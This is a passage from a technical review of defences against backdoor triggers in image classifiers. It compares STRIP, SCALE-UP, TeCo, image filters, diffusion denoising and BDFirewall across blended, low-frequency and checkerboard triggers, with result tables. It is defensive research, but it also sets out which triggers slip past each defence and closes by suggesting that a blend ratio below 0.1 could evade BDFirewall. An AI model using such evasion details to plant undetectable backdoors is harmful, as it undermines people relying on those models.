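*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on a strong trigger overriding everything else in the picture. The defender blends the incoming image with 100 clean images, one at a time, and runs each blend through the model. The score is the entropy of the model's predictions, the same measure of uncertainty that ABCS uses, averaged over the blends. A cat blended with a truck usually leaves the model unsure, so its entropy is high. If the cat carries a trigger, the model should still be certain that it sees an airplane, so its entropy should be low. The score measures uncertainty about each blend, not whether the answer changes between blends, so a model that confidently answered "truck" for one blend and "frog" for the next would also score close to zero.

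To set the threshold, the defender scores some clean images, fits a normal distribution to the scores and rejects any image that scores below, for example, the 1st percentile. This fixes the false alarm rate at about 1% without any knowledge of the trigger. Screening can be fairly quick. On GTSRB, ten blends were enough to detect one patch trigger, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6 milliseconds.

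STRIP's designers tested it against a blended trigger, a Hello Kitty image spread over whole CIFAR-10 images at 70% transparency (a blend ratio of 0.3). The attack on a small convolutional network had an ASR of 99.98%. The highest entropy of any triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest of any clean image was 0.0035, so a threshold between them would catch every triggered image with no false alarms. But the gap is narrow, and a larger sample could easily close it. The gap was much wider with a small opaque patch, where the corresponding values were about 0.000000008 and 0.029.

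Blending can weaken a faint trigger. If the defender averages the triggered image with a clean image $z$ in equal parts, the result is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x' + \tfrac{1}{2}z = \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,k + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\,x + \tfrac{1}{2}\,z$$

Averaging a triggered image with another image halves the trigger's weight, for example from 0.2 to 0.1. In Chen and colleagues' face experiments, models trained on noise at 0.2 hardly responded to it at 0.1. If the same happens here, the triggered image behaves like a clean one and passes the test. An opaque patch is also halved, but its weight only falls from 1 to 0.5. Adding the two images without halving them would keep the trigger at full strength but turn many bright areas white.

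*MISA* (2021) shows examples of STRIP failing on GTSRB and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The overlaid images looked so unlike the training data that the model no longer responded to the trigger. The entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

Success against Hello Kitty also doesn't carry over to every trigger that covers the whole image. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of STRIP on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet. The AUC was 0.989 for BadNets, but only 0.671 for TUAP and 0.475 for WaNet, where guessing would give 0.5. TUAP, like LF, adds one optimised pattern to the whole image, while WaNet warps the image.

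### Multiplying pixels and comparing corruptions

STRIP needs the model's probabilities, and many online services return only a class. SCALE-UP, the method that Guo and colleagues introduced, works with the class alone. The defender multiplies all pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cutting off anything above the maximum, and counts how often the prediction stays the same:

$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{\text{number of multiplied images with the same class as } x}{5}$$

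An image with a high scaled prediction consistency (SPC) score is suspicious. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and ISSBA (which makes a different invisible pattern for each image), poisoned models' confidence fell on clean images as the multiplier grew but stayed fairly high on triggered ones.

It is easy to see why this works for BadNets. Multiplication leaves a patch of pure black and white pixels unchanged, because black stays at 0 and white is already at the maximum. A blended cartoon is more complicated. Suppose its pixels are 0 and 250 and the blend ratio is 0.2:

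| Part of the photograph | After blending | After multiplying by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sky, value 200 | 160 and 210 | 255 and 255 |
| Dark coat, value 20 | 16 and 66 | 48 and 198 |

The cartoon vanishes from the sky but becomes three times as strong on the coat. A smooth trigger would also disappear from bright areas, and the cut-off would give it hard edges it didn't have in training. SCALE-UP might therefore work better on dark photographs than on bright ones. Guo and colleagues' main comparison doesn't test this, because its six attacks don't include Blended or LF.

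The paper also argues mathematically that triggered images keep their class when their pixel values are multiplied. The argument treats the network as a simpler kind of model. It applies when there are nearly as many poisoned images as clean ones, or when the network overfits the poisoned images, so it gives little assurance about an attack that poisons 0.1% of the data.

False alarms depend on the class, because in a poisoned model, clean images of some classes also tend to keep their label when their pixel values are multiplied. If clean ships usually score 0.8 and clean cats 0.2, a score of 0.8 is normal for a ship but suspicious for a cat. A defender with a few clean images per class can correct for this using the mean and standard deviation of each class's scores.

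TeCo, also included in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, instead checks whether a prediction is similarly robust to different kinds of corruption. The defender applies several kinds, such as blur, noise and compression, at increasing strength and records when each one changes the prediction. A clean image should withstand them to a similar degree, while a triggered image may withstand one and fail under another. BadNets showed this inconsistency in the LFBA study, surviving JPEG compression but not a light blur. LFBA largely survived both, so TeCo may be less effective at detecting low-frequency triggers.

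### What filters remove

A light Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. With a blur width of one pixel and a 3×3 window, the weights along each row and column are about 0.27, 0.45 and 0.27. Its effect on a pattern depends on how quickly the pattern changes:

- In a checkerboard that alternates at every pixel, both neighbours in a row have the opposite sign, which leaves 0.45 − 0.27 − 0.27, or about −0.1. After blurring in both directions, about 1% of the pattern remains.
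- In a checkerboard of 2×2 blocks, one neighbour has the same sign and the other the opposite, so they cancel out. This leaves 0.45 in each direction and about 20% overall.
- A wave that takes 32 pixels to complete a cycle keeps about 99% of its strength.

Blurring removes fine detail first, so a smooth trigger should pass through it almost intact. JPEG compression also removes fine detail first, but its rounding can erase a smooth pattern if it is faint enough, as it partly did with LFBA's trigger.

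Denoising defences add random noise to the image, then remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs are much stronger at low ones, so moderate noise hides fine detail and leaves broad shading visible. The diffusion model then redraws the detail to look like an ordinary photograph. This should remove a faint, fine-grained trigger but leave a smooth one in place.

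*BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested ZIP, an earlier diffusion-based defence, on PreAct-ResNet18 models with 10% poisoning. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ZIP reduced the attack success rate to 14.42% for Blended but left it at 97.61% for the low-frequency attack, LF. The gap was also large on CIFAR-10, at 29.30% and 77.91%, and on CIFAR-100, at 17.72% and 63.94%. ZIP also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 93% to between 77% and 78%.

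### Two checkerboards under the same filters

*Checkerboard*, from May 2026, compares the pixel-by-pixel checkerboard (fine) with the 2×2 version (coarse). Both change each pixel by 10 levels out of 255. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and no filter, the fine pattern had an ASR of 95.72% on ResNet-18, and the coarse one had 33.93%. An unpoisoned model assigned 5.20% of images with the fine pattern to the target class, so most of the fine pattern's success came from a learned backdoor.

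For the filter tests, the researchers raised the number of poisoned images to 100 for the coarse pattern but kept it at 20 for the fine one. The table also shows results with the trigger's strength doubled at test time.

| Filter on CIFAR-10 | Fine: ASR | Fine, doubled: ASR | Coarse: ASR | Coarse, doubled: ASR | Clean accuracy, fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.72% | 99.99% | not reported | not reported | 94.55% |
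| Gaussian blur, width 0.5 | 95.97% | 100.00% | 43.50% | 90.91% | 94.29% |
| Gaussian blur, width 1 | 0.67% | 0.67% | 70.84% | 99.84% | 93.08% |
| Gaussian blur, width 2 | 0.85% | 1.04% | 51.31% | 98.42% | 92.47% |
| 3×3 average | 65.07% | 88.57% | 23.92% | 81.17% | 93.00% |
| 5×5 average | 1.18% | 1.36% | 15.30% | 72.64% | 88.41% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 44.77% | 89.17% | 52.81% | 98.01% | 93.86% |
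| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.85% | 0.95% | 3.10% | 52.67% | 89.73% |
| Highest 4×4 DCT coefficients removed | 1.18% | 3.84% | 51.54% | 97.76% | 94.72% |
| Highest 16×16 DCT coefficients removed | 0.69% | 0.70% | 25.31% | 88.43% | 93.99% |

Strong filters nearly always stopped the fine pattern, even when the pattern's strength was doubled. The coarse pattern got through most of them, and doubling its strength restored much of the attack. Results were similar on 224-pixel photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, where a blur of width 1 left an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.53% for the fine pattern and 55.63% for the coarse one.

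The extra poisoned images also helped the coarse pattern, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. But they can't explain why increasing the blur's width from 0.5 to 1 raised the coarse pattern's ASR from 43.50% to 70.84%, when the same blur stopped the fine pattern. Perhaps the stronger blur removed fine texture that had interfered with the trigger. The 2×2 pattern is also only moderately coarse, halfway up the frequency range in each direction. LF changes more slowly, so a blur should weaken it less.

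Some of the results are hard to explain. A 3×3 Gaussian blur of width 2 is almost the same as a plain 3×3 average, yet the fine pattern's ASR was 0.85% under one and 65.07% under the other. The filters also lowered clean accuracy by only one or two points, while a light blur in the LFBA study lowered it by about 20 points on CIFAR-10. The networks here may have been trained on filtered images, which would let them adapt. If so, the small losses don't apply to someone who can only filter the inputs to a finished model.

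The researchers also tried a filter built for their own trigger. It measures how much of the checkerboard $Q$ an image contains, written $c(x)$, and subtracts that amount. If the attacker adds the pattern at strength $a$, the filtered image should be

$$(x + aQ) - (c(x) + a)\,Q = x - c(x)\,Q$$

The strength $a$ cancels out, so the triggered and clean images should become identical except where pixels had reached pure black or white. Yet the attack success rate was still 50.04% on CIFAR-10, and it rose to 89.19% when the attacker doubled the trigger. Clipped pixels may explain some of this, but the formula doesn't explain such a high rate.

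Screening did no better against the fine pattern. FREAK, a detector designed for high-frequency triggers, detected 49.05% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 13.86% of the clean ones.

### Removing each kind of trigger separately

BDFirewall, published in August 2025, uses a different filter for each of three kinds of trigger. Li and colleagues group triggers by how strongly they change the area they cover, and every image passes through three stages:

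1. For highly visible triggers, such as opaque patches, one network marks the parts of the image that look natural, and another repaints the rest.
2. For semi-visible triggers, which include Blended, LF and SIG, a network treats the photograph as noise and tries to recover the pattern underneath. The defender then subtracts that pattern from the image.
3. For barely visible triggers, such as WaNet's, the defender adds a little noise and removes it with 20 steps of a diffusion model.

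The defender trains the networks for the first two stages on artificial triggers and needs no access to the classifier. The table gives the results for PreAct-ResNet18 with 10% poisoning. The robust accuracies are for triggered images after filtering.

| Dataset | Trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 93.47% → 88.52% | 99.92% → 4.01% | 74.69% |
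| CIFAR-10 | LF | 93.19% → 88.27% | 99.27% → 4.41% | 79.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 70.48% → 60.41% | 93.66% → 8.87% | 49.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | LF | 69.66% → 58.67% | 89.31% → 8.73% | 48.72% |
| Imagenette | Blended | 88.96% → 86.90% | 98.78% → 7.93% | 67.31% |
| Imagenette | LF | 88.22% → 87.12% | 96.21% → 1.24% | 81.03% |

Only one of the nine repair methods in Lin and colleagues' 2024 comparison had a lower attack success rate than BDFirewall against Blended on CIFAR-10, and all nine required the model's weights. But BDFirewall reduces clean accuracy by about five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and ten or eleven on CIFAR-100, even if the model has no backdoor.

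About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images with the Hello Kitty trigger still got a wrong label. Subtraction may be partly responsible. Even if the second stage recovers the faint cartoon perfectly, subtracting it leaves $(1-\alpha)x$, which at a blend ratio of 0.2 is a darker photograph with a fifth less contrast.

The second stage lowers the ASR of Blended more than the third does. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 26.14% with only the second stage, 53.14% with only the third, and 4.03% with both. Adding noise before separating the pattern, instead of after, raised the final ASR to about 26%. The full process took 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 7.49 for ZIP, but it was still roughly 30 times slower than using the classifier alone.

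The test against Blended favoured the filter, because Li and colleagues trained the second stage on patterns blended at ratios between 0.1 and 0.4, and the attack used 0.2. The LF result is more impressive, because that attack adds an optimised pattern and rescales the image instead of blending. The filters also worked fairly well on CIFAR-10 after being trained on CIFAR-100. The ASR rose to 5.23% for Blended and 7.82% for LF, while clean accuracy fell to about 84%. An attacker who knew about the filter could try blending the pattern at a ratio below 0.1, since Chen and colleagues' face experiments suggest a model can still learn it.
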